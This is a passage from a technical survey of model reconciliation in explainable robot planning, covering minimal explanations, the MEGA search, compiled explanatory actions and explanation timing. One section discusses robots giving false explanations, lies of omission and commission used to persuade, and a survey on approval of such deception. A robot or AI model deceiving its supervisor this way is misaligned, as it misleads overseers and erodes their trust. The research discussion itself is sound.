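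The same thing happened in two of the Logistics problems. The approximate explanations had three edits and the exact ones had five. No complete explanation can be shorter than an MCE, so the approximate ones must have been incomplete. They took about 36 seconds to find, compared with 95 to 100 for the exact ones. The approximate search saved little time in the other ten problems, where its explanations had the right length.

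### What a short explanation leaves wrong

Even an exact MCE leaves the observer with false beliefs. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine a supervisor who asks a robot to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building and is puzzled by its roundabout route. The robot gives an MCE that mentions two piles of rubble. Later the supervisor hears that a wall by the pool has collapsed and asks why the robot didn't come in that way. That way is also blocked, but the robot hadn't said so. A different explanation, also with two edits, would have been an MME and avoided the question.

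More seriously, the supervisor may base later decisions on a map that the robot has only partly corrected. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues accept that one could call minimal explanations lies by omission, since these explanations may rely on people's false beliefs to stay short. An MME is safer for the current plan, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the next one.

The usual defence of leaving things out is that people explain selectively too. Social scientists count selectivity among the properties of a good explanation, doctors tell patients less than they tell their colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that an MCE leaves out the right things. A physics teacher skips relativity because the pupils won't need it for a while, whereas an MCE omits whatever isn't needed to justify one plan, even if the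 observer will need it an hour later.

There is also some evidence that people are less selective than the reply suggests. Sreedharan and colleagues asked participants to explain routes through a building to a teammate with a faulty map. The 12 who could explain as they liked mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Only the 10 told to use as little information as possible mostly gave MCEs. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so people might well be more selective when there are more differences to explain.

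How much to explain should probably depend on what the observer will do with the information. An MCE is enough for an observer who only has to approve one plan, and an MME is better for one who is likely to learn more while the robot is working. If observers will make their own decisions from the same map, the robot should correct anything that could affect those decisions, whether or not it matters to the current plan. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* moves in this direction with a system that can point out that the user is wrong about the starting situation even if the plan would be optimal either way.

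### If the edits need not be true

The published searches keep explanations true by allowing only edits that bring the mental model closer to the robot model. Without this rule, explanations can be shorter. In the swimming pool example, the robot could say that no door connects the engine room to the pool, or that rubble blocks the door. Both statements are false, but either one makes the robot's route look optimal with one edit instead of two. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first a lie of omission, because the robot denies part of its own model, and the second a lie of commission, because the robot invents something.

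Allowing lies gives the planner far more possibilities to search. If two models have 10 differences, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of true edits. If the planner can also make false edits, the number of possible models can grow as 2 to the power of the models' combined size. For two models with 30 facts each, that is 2⁶⁰, or more than a billion billion. The search may still end quickly if a single lie is enough.

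The greater danger is that the planner can use false edits to try to justify any plan, however bad, which is why Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the result persuasion. True edits can also make a mediocre plan look optimal, as they do for the road, but only if some of the truth supports it.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) reports a survey in which 147 people imagined a search-and-rescue team where one member gives a short, false explanation because the true one would take too long. Opinions were split, but overall more people approved than disapproved. Approval was highest, at about 60%, when a person was misleading a robot. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared except when the teammate was a robot. The survey provides little evidence of how people react to being deceived, since participants either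 imagined telling the lie or judged a robot that lied to somebody else.

Trust is harder to measure, and a lie that saves time today may damage trust for much longer. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. If a robot only told lies, people would stop trusting its explanations, and giving them would be pointless. The robot may also be wrong about the facts, for instance because of a faulty sensor, and people may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie that went wrong. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that doctors now deceive patients less than they used to, partly out of concern for trust. When a treatment failed after a deception, the verdict almost always went against the doctor, who had not obtained proper consent. They conclude that designers should either leave deception out or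 get people's consent to it beforehand.

A robot can sometimes be brief without lying by describing the situation more generally. In the rescue survey, it could say that the left and right halves of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map, which is true even though the planner had reasoned about individual piles of rubble. Of the participants who imagined a human teammate, 15% objected to this kind of explanation and more than half approved.

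## Searching over models for a plan and its explanation together

The search for an MCE starts with a plan and edits the mental model until that plan is optimal. MEGA also edits the mental model one step at a time, but starts without a plan. For each version of the mental model, it computes which plan the observer would expect and what that plan would cost the robot.

### Writing a model as a set of propositions

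A program that searches over models has to compare them and move between them in small steps. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore represent a planning model as a set of propositions, each stating one thing about the task.

| Proposition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| init-has-f | Fact f is true at the start |
| goal-has-f | The goal includes f |
| a-has-precondition-f | Action a requires f |
| a-has-add-effect-f | Action a makes f true |
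| a-has-del-effect-f | Action a makes f false |
| a-has-cost-c | Action a costs c |

Γ(M) is the set of propositions that describes model M. Two models differ wherever one set contains a proposition that the other lacks. In the Fetch example, the robot's set contains "move-has-precondition-hand-tucked", "move-has-precondition-crouched" and "tuck-has-add-effect-crouched", and the observer's set contains none of them.

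In Sreedharan and colleagues' method, each edit to the mental model adds one proposition that the robot model contains or removes one that it doesn't. Every edit is therefore true and brings the mental model one step closer to the robot model. The order of the edits makes no difference, so if the models differ in D propositions, there are 2ᴰ possible mental models, one for each combination of corrections the observer may have learned. Fetch has three differences and therefore eight models.

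Correcting a cost takes two edits in this scheme. To change the bridge's cost from 6 to 20, the search has to remove "bridge-has-cost-6" and add "bridge-has-cost-20", and between those edits the bridge has either no cost or two costs. It is simpler to let a single edit replace the old cost with the new one, which is how the three-route example counts it.

The number of edits also depends on how general each proposition is. In a building with ten rooms, "move" covers 90 actions, one for each ordered pair of rooms. If the program lists them all, one missing precondition becomes 90 differences. Chakraborti and colleagues instead edited the general description of each action in their tests, so one edit corrected every instance.

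### MEGA step by step

MEGA needs to know the cost of the robot's cheapest plan, so it first solves the task in the robot model. The search that Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2019 then goes as follows:

1. Put the unedited mental model in a queue, and record it as the best candidate so far.
2. Take the model with the fewest edits out of the queue.
3. Call a planner to find the optimal plans in that model. These are the plans the observer would expect after hearing the edits.
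4. Find which of these plans costs the robot least. The model's score is the number of edits plus α times that plan's extra cost.
5. If the score is lower than the best candidate's score, or equal to it, make this model the best candidate.
6. If any of the plans from step 3 is also optimal in the robot model, stop. Return the best candidate's plan and edits.
7. Otherwise, create every model that is one more true edit away, add those that the search hasn't examined yet to the queue, and go back to step 2.

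The paper calls this an A\* search. A\* normally orders its queue by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, but MEGA's pseudocode has no such estimate. MEGA examines the unedited model first, then all models with one edit, then those with two, and so on.

Step 5 accepts equal scores, so when two models tie, the search keeps the one it examines later, which often has more edits and a lower-cost plan. In the three-route example, the road and the tunnel tie at α = 0.25, and MEGA returns the tunnel. A designer who prefers the shorter explanation can change step 5 to require a strictly lower score.

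A literal implementation of the pseudocode may fail when α = 0. If the robot can't carry out any of the plans the observer expects, the extra cost is infinite, and the program multiplies zero by infinity. In standard floating-point arithmetic the result is "not a number", and every comparison with it is false. If this happens at the unedited model, no later model can replace it as the best candidate, and MEGA returns a plan that the robot can't execute. The program should check for impossible plans separately.

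The other problem is duplicate work. The search can reach a model with two edits by making them in either order, and the pseudocode checks whether a model has already been examined only when adding it to the queue. Unless the queue discards duplicates, a model can be queued several times before it is first examined, and the planner solves it again each time it comes out. With ten differences, this could mean 9.9 million planner calls instead of 1,024. Checking again when a model leaves the queue prevents the repeated calls.

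### The search on the three-route example

In the three-route example, the observer is wrong about the tunnel, the bridge and the stairs. The table gives the score of each of the eight possible models, in general and for α = 0.2.

| Corrections the observer has heard | Plan they expect | Extra cost | Score | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bridge | 12 | 12α | 2.4 |
| Tunnel | Bridge | 12 | 1 + 12α | 3.4 |
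| Bridge | Road | 4 | 1 + 4α | 1.8 |
| Stairs | Bridge | 12 | 1 + 12α | 3.4 |
| Tunnel, bridge | Tunnel | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Tunnel, stairs | Bridge | 12 | 2 + 12α | 4.4 |
| Bridge, stairs | Road | 4 | 2 + 4α | 2.8 |
| All three | Tunnel | 0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The search starts with the unedited model, where the observer expects the bridge, and the score is 2.4. Among the models with one edit, the one that corrects the bridge's cost scores 1.8, the best so far. The search stops at the model with the tunnel and bridge corrections, because the observer then expects the tunnel, which is also the robot's cheapest plan. That model scores 2, which is worse than 1.8, so MEGA returns the road and the single correction about the bridge.

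The search can therefore stop at one model and return an answer from another. It examines five models if the one that stops it comes first among those with two edits, and seven if that model comes last. It never examines the model with all three corrections.

### Why the search can stop there

Suppose the search stops at a model with k edits. Some plan is optimal both in that model and for the robot, so its extra cost is zero and its score is k. Every model still in the queue has at least k edits, and any model generated from those has more. Since extra cost can't be negative, none of these models can score below k. The best candidate found so far already scores k or less, so searching further can't find a better one.

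The search is certain to stop, because after D edits the mental model is identical to the robot model and so has the same optimal plans.

Neither the order of the queue nor the stopping rule depends on α, so the search examines the same models for every α and only the scores change. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a robot can run the search once and recalculate the scores whenever α changes, for instance because the robot has more bandwidth.

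To use this, an implementer has to save more than the pseudocode does, because the pseudocode keeps only the best candidate. It is enough to store, for each number of edits, the lowest-cost plan found and the edits that justify it. For the three routes, the entries are the bridge at a cost of 20 with no edits, the road at 12 with one edit, and the tunnel at 8 with two.

These entries also include compromises that no weight selects, such as the road when it costs 16. Sreedharan and colleagues note in their book that the search can give each edit its own cost if some edits are harder to communicate than others. The queue must then put the lowest total edit cost first, and the stopping argument still holds.

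When α is fixed in advance, the search could often stop sooner than the published rule allows. At α = 0.2, the best score after checking all the models with one edit is 1.8. Every remaining model has at least two edits and therefore scores at least 2, so the search could end after four models. At α = 0.05, the bridge scores 0.6 with no explanation, so the search could end after the first model. But the saved results would then no longer cover every other α.

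According to the paper, the search ends only after exploring all the models that contain an MCE, but the pseudocode stops at the first one. The best score is the same either way, but a designer who wants to choose between equally short explanations should let the search finish all the models with k edits.

### When even the expected plan is impossible

In the rescue demonstration with Fetch, the robot can't follow the path the commander expects, so the unedited mental model gets an infinite score. The search then moves on to models with one edit.

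One of those edits removes the commander's false belief that the way from point p1 to point p8 is clear. The commander then expects the robot to clear the rubble between p2 and p3, which it can do. Chakraborti and colleagues call this the most explicable plan, though it still needs that one edit. At higher values of α, Fetch takes its lowest-cost path and makes two more edits to tell the commander that the ways from p6 to p7 and from p7 to p5 are open.

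The longer explanation contains the shorter one, so a robot could give the longer one in stages. The paper suggests something similar for a robot whose software update lets it perform complex new manoeuvres. To avoid alarming the user, the robot could reveal part of the new model at first and otherwise behave as it did before.

The saved results can help with this as long as the task stays the same and the observer has heard only edits from the explanation at which the search stopped. Suppose that explanation has k edits and the observer has heard one. The robot's cheapest plan now needs k − 1 more. Any better compromise would need fewer than k − 1 more, so fewer than k in total, and the search has already examined every model with fewer than k edits. If the observer has learned something outside that explanation, the robot may have to search further.

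### Choosing among equally cheap plans

The search for an MCE moves through the same models in the same order, but at each one it asks whether a particular plan is now optimal. MEGA asks whether any plan is optimal for both the observer and the robot. (The names can be confusing, because the book by Sreedharan and colleagues uses "MEGA" for the fixed-plan search as well.)

The ferry costs the same as the tunnel but is easier to explain. MEGA stops as soon as it corrects the cost of the bridge, because the observer then expects the ferry. It returns an explanation with one edit for any α high enough to rule out the bridge.

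Chakraborti and colleagues say that MEGA finds explanations shorter than the "shortest possible" ones from their earlier work. Those were the shortest for one given plan, whereas MEGA can find the shortest across all of the robot's lowest-cost plans. MEGA solves a harder problem but may examine fewer models. With the ferry available, it examines at most four, while the search for the tunnel's MCE examines at least five.

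### Why one optimal plan per model is not enough

Several plans can be optimal in the same mental model but have very different costs for the robot. MEGA has to check all of them to calculate the score and to determine when to stop.

In the ford example, the observer thinks the ford and the bridge each cost 6, but the ford would really cost the robot 200. The exact version of MEGA scores the unedited mental model using the bridge, which has an extra cost of 12. With α = 0.1, the score is 1.2, and the robot takes the bridge without explaining anything.

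The approximate version, MEGA-approx, considers only the first optimal plan the planner returns. If that plan uses the ford, the unedited model scores 19.2. The best score is then 2.2, which comes from correcting the observer about the ford, an unnecessary explanation, and still taking the bridge.

If the first plan is impossible for the robot, the approximate version rejects that mental model, even if another plan would have suited both the robot and the observer. It can also miss a plan that should have stopped the search, and so produce a longer explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate version no longer guarantees the shortest explanation, or the most explicable plan when α = 0. A high enough α still guarantees one of the robot's lowest-cost plans, though the explanation may be longer than necessary.

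These losses are accepted because the number of optimal plans can be enormous. If a rover has to take ten unrelated measurements in one place, and their order doesn't affect the cost, there are 3,628,800 equally good plans. The 2017 pseudocode tested only one optimal plan per model, as did the version in *Explicability versus Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018). The loop over all optimal plans appeared in a 2019 paper, but the planner runs in that paper still used the approximate version.

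An implementer could get the exact score without listing every plan. The planner would look for a plan that works in both the robot model and the edited mental model, minimizing its cost in the mental model first and using its cost in the robot model only to break ties. If the resulting plan is optimal in the mental model, its cost in the robot model is the one MEGA needs. If it isn't, the robot can't carry out any plan that is optimal in the mental model. But the planner would have to track two sets of facts at once, as it does when explanations become actions in the plan.

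### How long the search took

Chakraborti and colleagues timed the approximate version on three problems from the Mars rover domain, with the cautious Martian observer, and three from Barman, in which a two-handed robot mixes cocktails. The Barman robot can fill a glass or shake a drink without keeping a hand free, but onlookers think it needs a free hand, so they expect it to put the glass down before it picks up the shaker.

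Each cell gives the number of edits in the explanation, followed by the time in seconds.

| Problem | 2 differences (4 models) | 7 differences (128 models) | 10 differences (1,024 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 0 edits, 1.2 s | 1 edit, 5.8 s | 3 edits, 144 s |
| Rover 2 | 1 edit, 1.8 s | 5 edits, 126 s | 6 edits, 1,062 s |
| Rover 3 | 0 edits, 8.4 s | 2 edits, 10 s | 3 edits, 53 s |
| Barman 1 | 2 edits, 19 s | 6 edits, 164 s | 6 edits, 5,576 s |
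| Barman 2 | 2 edits, 2.4 s | 4 edits, 58 s | 6 edits, 953 s |
| Barman 3 | 2 edits, 45 s | 5 edits, 4,184 s | 6 edits, 5,062 s |

Increasing the number of differences from two to ten multiplies the number of possible models by 256. The time for the first Barman problem grew by a factor of about 300, from 19 seconds to more than an hour and a half, while the time for the third Rover problem grew by a factor of only six.

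Part of the reason is the length of the explanation. To return an explanation with six edits, the search must first examine every model with five or fewer, which is 638 models when there are ten differences. For an explanation with three edits, it must first examine only 56. Among the Rover problems with ten differences, the two whose explanations had three edits took 53 and 144 seconds, while the one whose explanation had six took 1,062 seconds.

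The individual planning problems also vary in difficulty, so a designer can't predict the run time from the number of differences alone. With seven differences, the first Barman problem required at least 121 of the 128 models and took about 1.3 seconds per model, assuming the program solved each one once. On the same assumption, the third Barman problem took more than 30 seconds per model.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe these times as comparable to those of the fixed-plan search. The MCE searches in the earlier Rover tests were generally quicker, but they returned only one or two edits and were run on different problems, so the times are weak evidence of which method is faster. One practical advantage of MEGA is that the robot works out the explanation while it plans, so the observer doesn't have to ask for one and then wait.

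In 2026 Sreedharan and Bercher used a breadth-first search over models to find explanations for fixed plans. They tested it on 100 problems, each with five differences in the initial state and therefore 32 possible models. The search found an explanation for every problem within the 30-minute limit, and average times for groups of five problems ranged from 2 to 50 seconds. They attribute these results to the short explanations, whose average length per group ranged from 1 to 3.6 edits.

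Searching over models is therefore practical when the robot and the observer disagree about only a few things, or when a short explanation is enough. It becomes unreliable when there are many differences and the robot's lowest-cost plans need long explanations. With 20 differences there are more than a million possible models, and the search would have to solve 21,700 planning problems before it reached any explanation with six edits.

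## Inserting explanations into the plan as actions

A designer can write all the versions of the mental model into one planning problem, rather than solving a separate problem for each version as MEGA does. For each difference between its model and the mental model, the robot gets an extra action that makes one edit to the mental model. An ordinary planner then decides which of these actions to use along with the actions that do the task.

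Sreedharan and colleagues introduced this approach in a 2020 paper and called it expectation-aware planning. The planner receives the robot model and the mental model. It has to find a plan and a set of true edits to the mental model such that the plan is valid in both the robot model and the edited mental model. This requirement is weaker than MEGA's because the observer only has to believe that the plan works. They may still know of a plan they think is better, so a planner that also has to convince them that no other plan is better needs an additional test.

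An explanatory action is a step in the plan that makes an edit, for instance by telling the observer that a path is clear. A plan with such steps is a self-explaining plan. Some task actions, such as opening a door the observer thought was locked, also inform the observer just by being seen.

### Putting both models into one problem

Translating one kind of planning problem into another is known as compilation. This one takes five steps:

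1. For every fact p, add a second fact B(p), which means that the observer believes p. The planner can then track the real situation and the observer's picture of it side by side.
2. For every difference between the models' actions or goals, add a switch. If the observer doesn't know about a precondition or effect, its switch starts off. If they believe in one that doesn't exist, its switch starts on.
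3. Merge the robot's version of each action with the observer's version, using the switches to determine which parts of the observer's version currently apply.
4. For every difference, add an explanatory action that flips the switch. Its cost is the cost of communicating that edit.
5. Add an opening action that sets up the robot's facts, the observer's beliefs and the switches, and a closing action that checks the goal in both models.

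False beliefs about the initial state are simpler to correct, because the explanatory action can change B(p) directly.

The merging step does most of the work. Let pre_R(a) be the preconditions of action a in the robot model and pre_H(a) its preconditions in the mental model. The merged action requires

- every p in pre_R(a)
- B(p) for every p that is in both pre_R(a) and pre_H(a)
- B(p) for every p that is in only one of them, but only while the switch for that precondition is on.

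The robot can therefore take an action only if it is possible and the observer believes it is. The action then changes the real facts according to the robot's model and the belief facts according to the observer's current version of the action.

In the paper's example, an action moves the robot from point p1 to point p2. The path has to be clear, but the observer thinks the robot can drive over debris.

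| | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is at p1 | The robot is at p1 |
| | The path is clear | The path is clear |
| | | The observer believes the robot is at p1 |
| | | If the switch is on, the observer believes the path is clear |
| Effects | The robot is at p2 and no longer at p1 | The robot is at p2 and no longer at p1 |
| | | The observer believes the robot is at p2 and no longer at p1 |

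The matching explanatory action has no preconditions, and its only effect is to turn the switch on. (In the version of this listing in the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, the last precondition lacks its second half, the observer's belief that the path is clear. Anyone who builds from the book should put it back.)

The switches interact in the Fetch example. After compilation, "tuck" always makes the observer believe that the arm is tucked, but it makes them believe that the torso is down only if the switch for the tuck effect is on. If the robot explains only the torso rule, "move" requires the observer to believe that the torso is down. Nothing in the plan has given them that belief, so the planner can't use "move". If the robot also explains the tuck effect, the plan works again.

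A task with n facts and D differences needs about 2n + D facts after compilation, so the description grows in proportion to the original. The number of possible combinations of facts still grows exponentially, as in any planning problem. But a planner can avoid most of them by using heuristics, which estimate how far a situation is from the goal. MEGA's search over models has no such guidance. In the worst case, finding a valid solution to the compiled task is no harder than ordinary planning.

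### Why one extra fact per belief is enough

Epistemic planning is planning over what agents know or believe. In its most general form, it is undecidable. Sreedharan and colleagues' problem is an unusually simple case, so they could use an ordinary planner. They solved it by adapting a 2015 compilation by Christian Muise and colleagues.

In this simple case, the observer sees or hears every explanation, and the robot knows everything the observer believes. The observer also believes each fact to be either true or false. If the observer might believe neither, the planner would need two belief facts for each original fact, one for believing it is true and one for believing it is false, as well as rules to keep the beliefs consistent.

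The planner doesn't have to consider beliefs about beliefs, either. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reason about what other agents know, includes a task in which agent 0 must know that agent 1 knows that a bowl is on a table. The benchmark's compiler also produces an ordinary planning problem, but it has to create one fact for each agent's knowledge of where the bowl is and another for agent 0's knowledge of what agent 1 knows. Each further level of nesting needs more facts of this kind.

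### Why the planner keeps quiet about the blocked shortcut

The compilation so far guarantees only that the observer thinks the plan will work. Fetch's usual plan meets this requirement without any explanation, because the observer thinks the tuck is pointless but doesn't think it makes the plan fail.

Some edits to the mental model make more things possible, such as telling the observer that a path is clear or that an action doesn't have a precondition. Others make fewer things possible, such as telling the observer that a path is blocked or that an action has an extra precondition. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that preconditions only require facts to be true, never false. Under that assumption, any plan that works after an edit of the second kind would also have worked before it. The edit can't help to make the plan valid, and it adds to the plan's cost, so a planner that is only required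 to find valid plans always leaves it out.

Unfortunately, observers often need to hear edits like these. People are puzzled by a detour because they think a shortcut is open, and they stay puzzled until someone tells them it is blocked.

One such shortcut is the blocked corridor that the commander expects the robot to follow in the rescue example used for the soft objective. On the map, the blocked stretch runs from P16 to the robot's goal, P17. The robot's best route passes from P2 to P3, where the commander wrongly believes there is a fire. A planner that needs only a valid plan takes the best route and explains that the way from P2 to P3 is clear. The commander then accepts that the route is possible, but still wonders why the robot didn't use the corridor.

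### Testing for optimality at the goal

Sreedharan and colleagues fix this by changing the planner's goal test, the check that decides whether a plan is finished. Whenever the planner reaches the goal, it computes the cost of the best plan in the edited mental model. If the robot's plan costs more than that, the planner rejects it and keeps searching. If the planner tries candidates in order of total cost, the first to pass is the best balanced plan.

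The tunnel, the road and the bridge illustrate the process. Suppose each edit adds 5 to the total.

| Plan and explanation | Total | Best plan in the edited mental model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, no explanation | 12 | Bridge, at 6 | Rejected |
| Tunnel, observer told it is open | 13 | Bridge, at 6 | Rejected |
| Road, bridge cost corrected | 17 | Road, at 12 | Accepted |

The planner may try the road with a correction about the tunnel or about the stairs, since both options also total 17, but it rejects them because the observer still prefers the bridge. It reaches the same answer as MEGA.

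This example goes slightly beyond the 2020 paper, which assumes that the robot and the observer agree about costs. A switch for a cost is easy to add, because no task action depends on it and only the goal test uses it. But most planners keep only the cheapest way of reaching each state, which can make them miss the best plan when the robot and the observer disagree about costs. The road and the bridge lead to the same state, with the robot on the far side of the site. If each edit adds 10, the best choice is the bridge, at 20, but the planner has already reached the far side by road for 12, so it discards the bridge. It then rejects the unexplained road at the goal test and ends up with the road and one correction, at 22. To avoid this, the planner has to keep track of both costs. It doesn't need to when the costs agree, because a more expensive plan can't be optimal for the observer either.

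Even when the goal test works correctly, it adds computation, because the planner must solve another planning problem for every new set of edits that reaches the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the planner never has to repeat the calculation for the same set, but with D differences there can still be 2ᴰ sets, the same number MEGA faces in the worst case. The compilation avoids solving that many problems only if few of the sets reach the goal test.

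The planner also wastes effort because its heuristics estimate the cost of reaching the goal without accounting for the extra test. It therefore examines every cheaper valid plan that fails the test before it finds one that passes. Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach a simple first step and suggest that better pruning and heuristics could help. For example, if all the explanations come first, the planner could calculate the observer's best plan as soon as it has chosen the edits, and abandon any plan once its cost exceeds that plan's cost.

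The soft version of the objective lets some surprise remain, so the planner adds a penalty for surprise to the cost of the plan's last action instead of rejecting the plan. It still has to solve the edited mental model to calculate the penalty.

### The rescue robot explains twice, or once

In the paper's demonstration, the rescue robot can go through a door at P8 instead of taking its best route or a path blocked by rubble. The commander wrongly believes the door is locked. When the robot opens it, the commander can see that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't have to tell them.

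Moving between two points and opening the door each cost 10. Going through the door costs 20, and clearing the rubble costs 50. Sreedharan and colleagues ran the planner with the cost of each explanation set to either 1 or 100.

When an explanation costs 1, the robot first tells the commander that the way from P2 to P3 is clear and that the way from P16 to P17 is blocked. It then takes its best route, which has eight moves and costs 80. When an explanation costs 100, the robot goes through the door. That plan costs 100, made up of 70 for seven moves, 10 to open the door and 20 to go through it. The robot only needs to explain that the way from P16 to P17 is blocked. The paper prints both plans without these totals.

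| Cost of each explanation | Best route, two explanations | Door, one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **82** | 101 |
| 100 | 280 | **200** |

The door adds 20 to the plan cost and saves one explanation, so the robot's choice changes at an explanation cost of 20. Any explanation cost between 21 and 100 would have produced the same behaviour as 100.

The door is worth using only because opening it shows the commander that it is unlocked, without a separate explanation. If the robot had to explain this, both routes would need two explanations, and the door would be the worse choice at any explanation cost. MEGA can't find this plan as a balanced plan with one explanation, because it can't represent a task action that changes the mental model.

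Sreedharan and colleagues then replaced the strict test with a penalty for surprise. The robot still went through the door but no longer mentioned the blocked corridor. The penalty must therefore have been no more than 100, the cost of the explanation the robot left out. Whether this is an improvement depends on the commander, who sees the robot take a longer route without learning why.

Giving each explanation its own action also lets a designer restrict explanations more realistically. An explanatory action can have preconditions like any other action, so the designer could require the robot to be in radio contact before it explains anything.

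### How cheap explanations must be

A designer who wants the robot always to follow its own best plan can make the explanatory actions cheap, which has the same effect as a large α in MEGA. Sreedharan and colleagues' condition is that the costs of all these actions add up to no more than g, the gap between the robot's cheapest plan and its next cheapest. The theorem behind it assumes that there is an explanatory action for every difference between the models and that task actions don't inform the observer. If the condition holds, the cheapest plan that passes the optimality test has three properties:

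- its task actions form an optimal plan in the robot model
- its explanatory actions form an MCE for that plan
- no other optimal plan of the robot's has a cheaper MCE.

In the proof, if the robot follows its lowest-cost plan and explains every difference, the total cost is at most the cost of that plan plus g. Any plan that is not optimal for the robot costs at least that much even without any explanation, so its total cannot be lower. Once the task plan is guaranteed to be optimal, only the explanation cost is left to reduce, which gives the other two properties.

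The condition is sufficient but can be much stricter than necessary. The rescue map has three differences, and all the action costs are multiples of 10, so g is at least 10. An explanation cost below 10/3 therefore guarantees that the robot keeps to its best route. (The door breaks the assumption about task actions, but the argument about the robot's plan still holds, because the robot can always explain everything.) The robot actually keeps to that route until an explanation costs 20. The theorem also has to cover cases where the robot must explain all three differences to justify its best plan and none to justify the alternative. Here it must explain two for its best plan and one for the alternative.

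### Five domains, with an unclear time limit

Sreedharan and colleagues compared the compilation with the approximate version of MEGA on five standard test domains, with 15 problems in each. The models differed in five places in Gripper and Driverlog and in ten places in the other domains. All the explanatory actions had to come at the start of the plan, and each cost twice as much as a task action.

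| Domain | Solved by compilation | Solved by approximate MEGA | Average seconds, compilation | Average seconds, approximate MEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 | 569 | 2,319 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 | 59 | 3,382 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 | 2,302 | 2,094 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 | 2,740 | 3,159 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 3,187 | 3,600 |
| Total | 39 | 22 | | |

The compilation solved 39 of the 75 problems and approximate MEGA solved 22, even though the compilation has to return the best balanced plan and approximate MEGA may return a worse one. Most of the difference comes from Elevator. In the other four domains, the compilation solved 24 of 60 problems and approximate MEGA solved 21.

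Approximate MEGA did better than the compilation only in Gripper, by one problem. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest this is because Gripper had the fewest differences between the models, five, which leaves only 32 versions of the mental model to search. This may be part of the reason, but the compilation did better in Driverlog, which also had five differences.

The run times are hard to interpret. The paper gives a time limit of 30 minutes and says that unsolved problems counted as 1,800 seconds, so no average should be above 1,800. Most are, and approximate MEGA's average for Satellite, where it solved nothing, is exactly 3,600. The real limit was probably an hour. If so, the compilation took about 100 seconds on average for the Blocksworld problems it solved, and approximate MEGA took about 2,100 for those it solved, a much larger gap than one would expect from the number of problems each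 solved. But an hour doesn't fit the Gripper figures either. The compilation left ten Gripper problems unsolved, which at 3,600 seconds each would bring its average to at least 2,400, and the paper reports 2,302.

The numbers of solved problems are therefore better evidence than the times. They suggest that the compilation is worth trying first when the models have many differences, but it failed on almost half of the problems, including 13 of the 15 in Satellite.

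### Later versions

*Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, combines the compilation with MEGA's line of research and adds studies with human participants. The main advantage it claims for self-explaining plans is still that the planner can weigh explanations against plan cost without searching through the differences between the models.

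The weakest part of the 2020 method is the optimality check, which sits outside the compiled problem, so the planner's heuristics can't guide it. Sreedharan and Bercher moved the check into the compiled problem in 2026. Their compilation keeps the explanatory actions but adds a second stage that looks for a lower-cost plan in the edited mental model. An explanation is accepted only if that stage finds no such plan. They also show that any difference between two models can be rewritten as a difference in the initial state, with an extra fact that turns a precondition or effect on and off, much like the switches. However, their method explains a plan that the robot has already chosen, so the robot can't use it to choose the door when the best route needs too much explaining.

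Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the observer only watches. In Shekhar (2024), a person and a robot work towards a shared goal, and the planner adds communication where a false belief would hinder them. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) presents Epistemic Pike, an algorithm that makes decisions while the team is already working. When agents disagree about which plans are feasible, it can either adapt to the others or communicate to resolve the disagreement.

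Ready-made planners are also useful when the robot can't correct the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses them to find plans that reveal the robot's goal to the observer. It rewrites the robot's model from the observer's perspective, including the observer's errors, because a plan has to be legible in the model the observer uses to judge it. The belief facts in the 2020 compilation serve a similar purpose, but there the planner can also change them through explanatory actions that add to the plan's cost.

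## Deciding when to explain: before, during or after execution

When explanations are steps in the plan, the planner also decides when the robot gives them. An explanatory action has the same cost anywhere in the plan, so minimizing cost does not favor explaining early or late. However, the timing can affect whether a step makes sense to the observer when it happens.

### Approving a plan and watching one

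Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish between a plan the robot proposes and a plan it is carrying out. A commander who has to approve a plan reads all of it first, so the robot must make every edit the plan depends on before the commander decides. A commander who watches the robot at work needs each edit only by the time the robot reaches the step it concerns, and may learn some facts just by watching.

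Some systems have a planning stage and an execution stage. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edit a step-by-step plan from a language-model assistant, and the assistant then carries it out one step at a time. A robot that worked this way would have to do most of its explaining in the planning stage.

A robot that someone is watching can explain everything before it starts, explain each action just before performing it, let the observer learn from the action itself, or wait until somebody asks. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines timing by comparing the time of the explanation, t_E, with the time of the event it explains, t_X. The explanation comes before the event if t_E < t_X, during it if t_E = t_X and after it if t_E > t_X. An explanation of why Fetch tucks its arm therefore counts as "before" even if Fetch has already picked up the block, as long as it hasn't yet tucked its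 arm.

A robot that waits for a question avoids giving explanations nobody needs. The question also helps it work out what the person has misunderstood, which is useful when it doesn't know their mental model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* builds on earlier systems that inferred the mental model through dialogue. But if the robot waits, the person has to be puzzled before they get an explanation, and they may stop the robot instead of asking.

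### Explaining an action before its first use

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a common-sense rule that any explanation about an action must come before the robot first performs it. Otherwise, the observer may have to revise what they thought earlier steps did.

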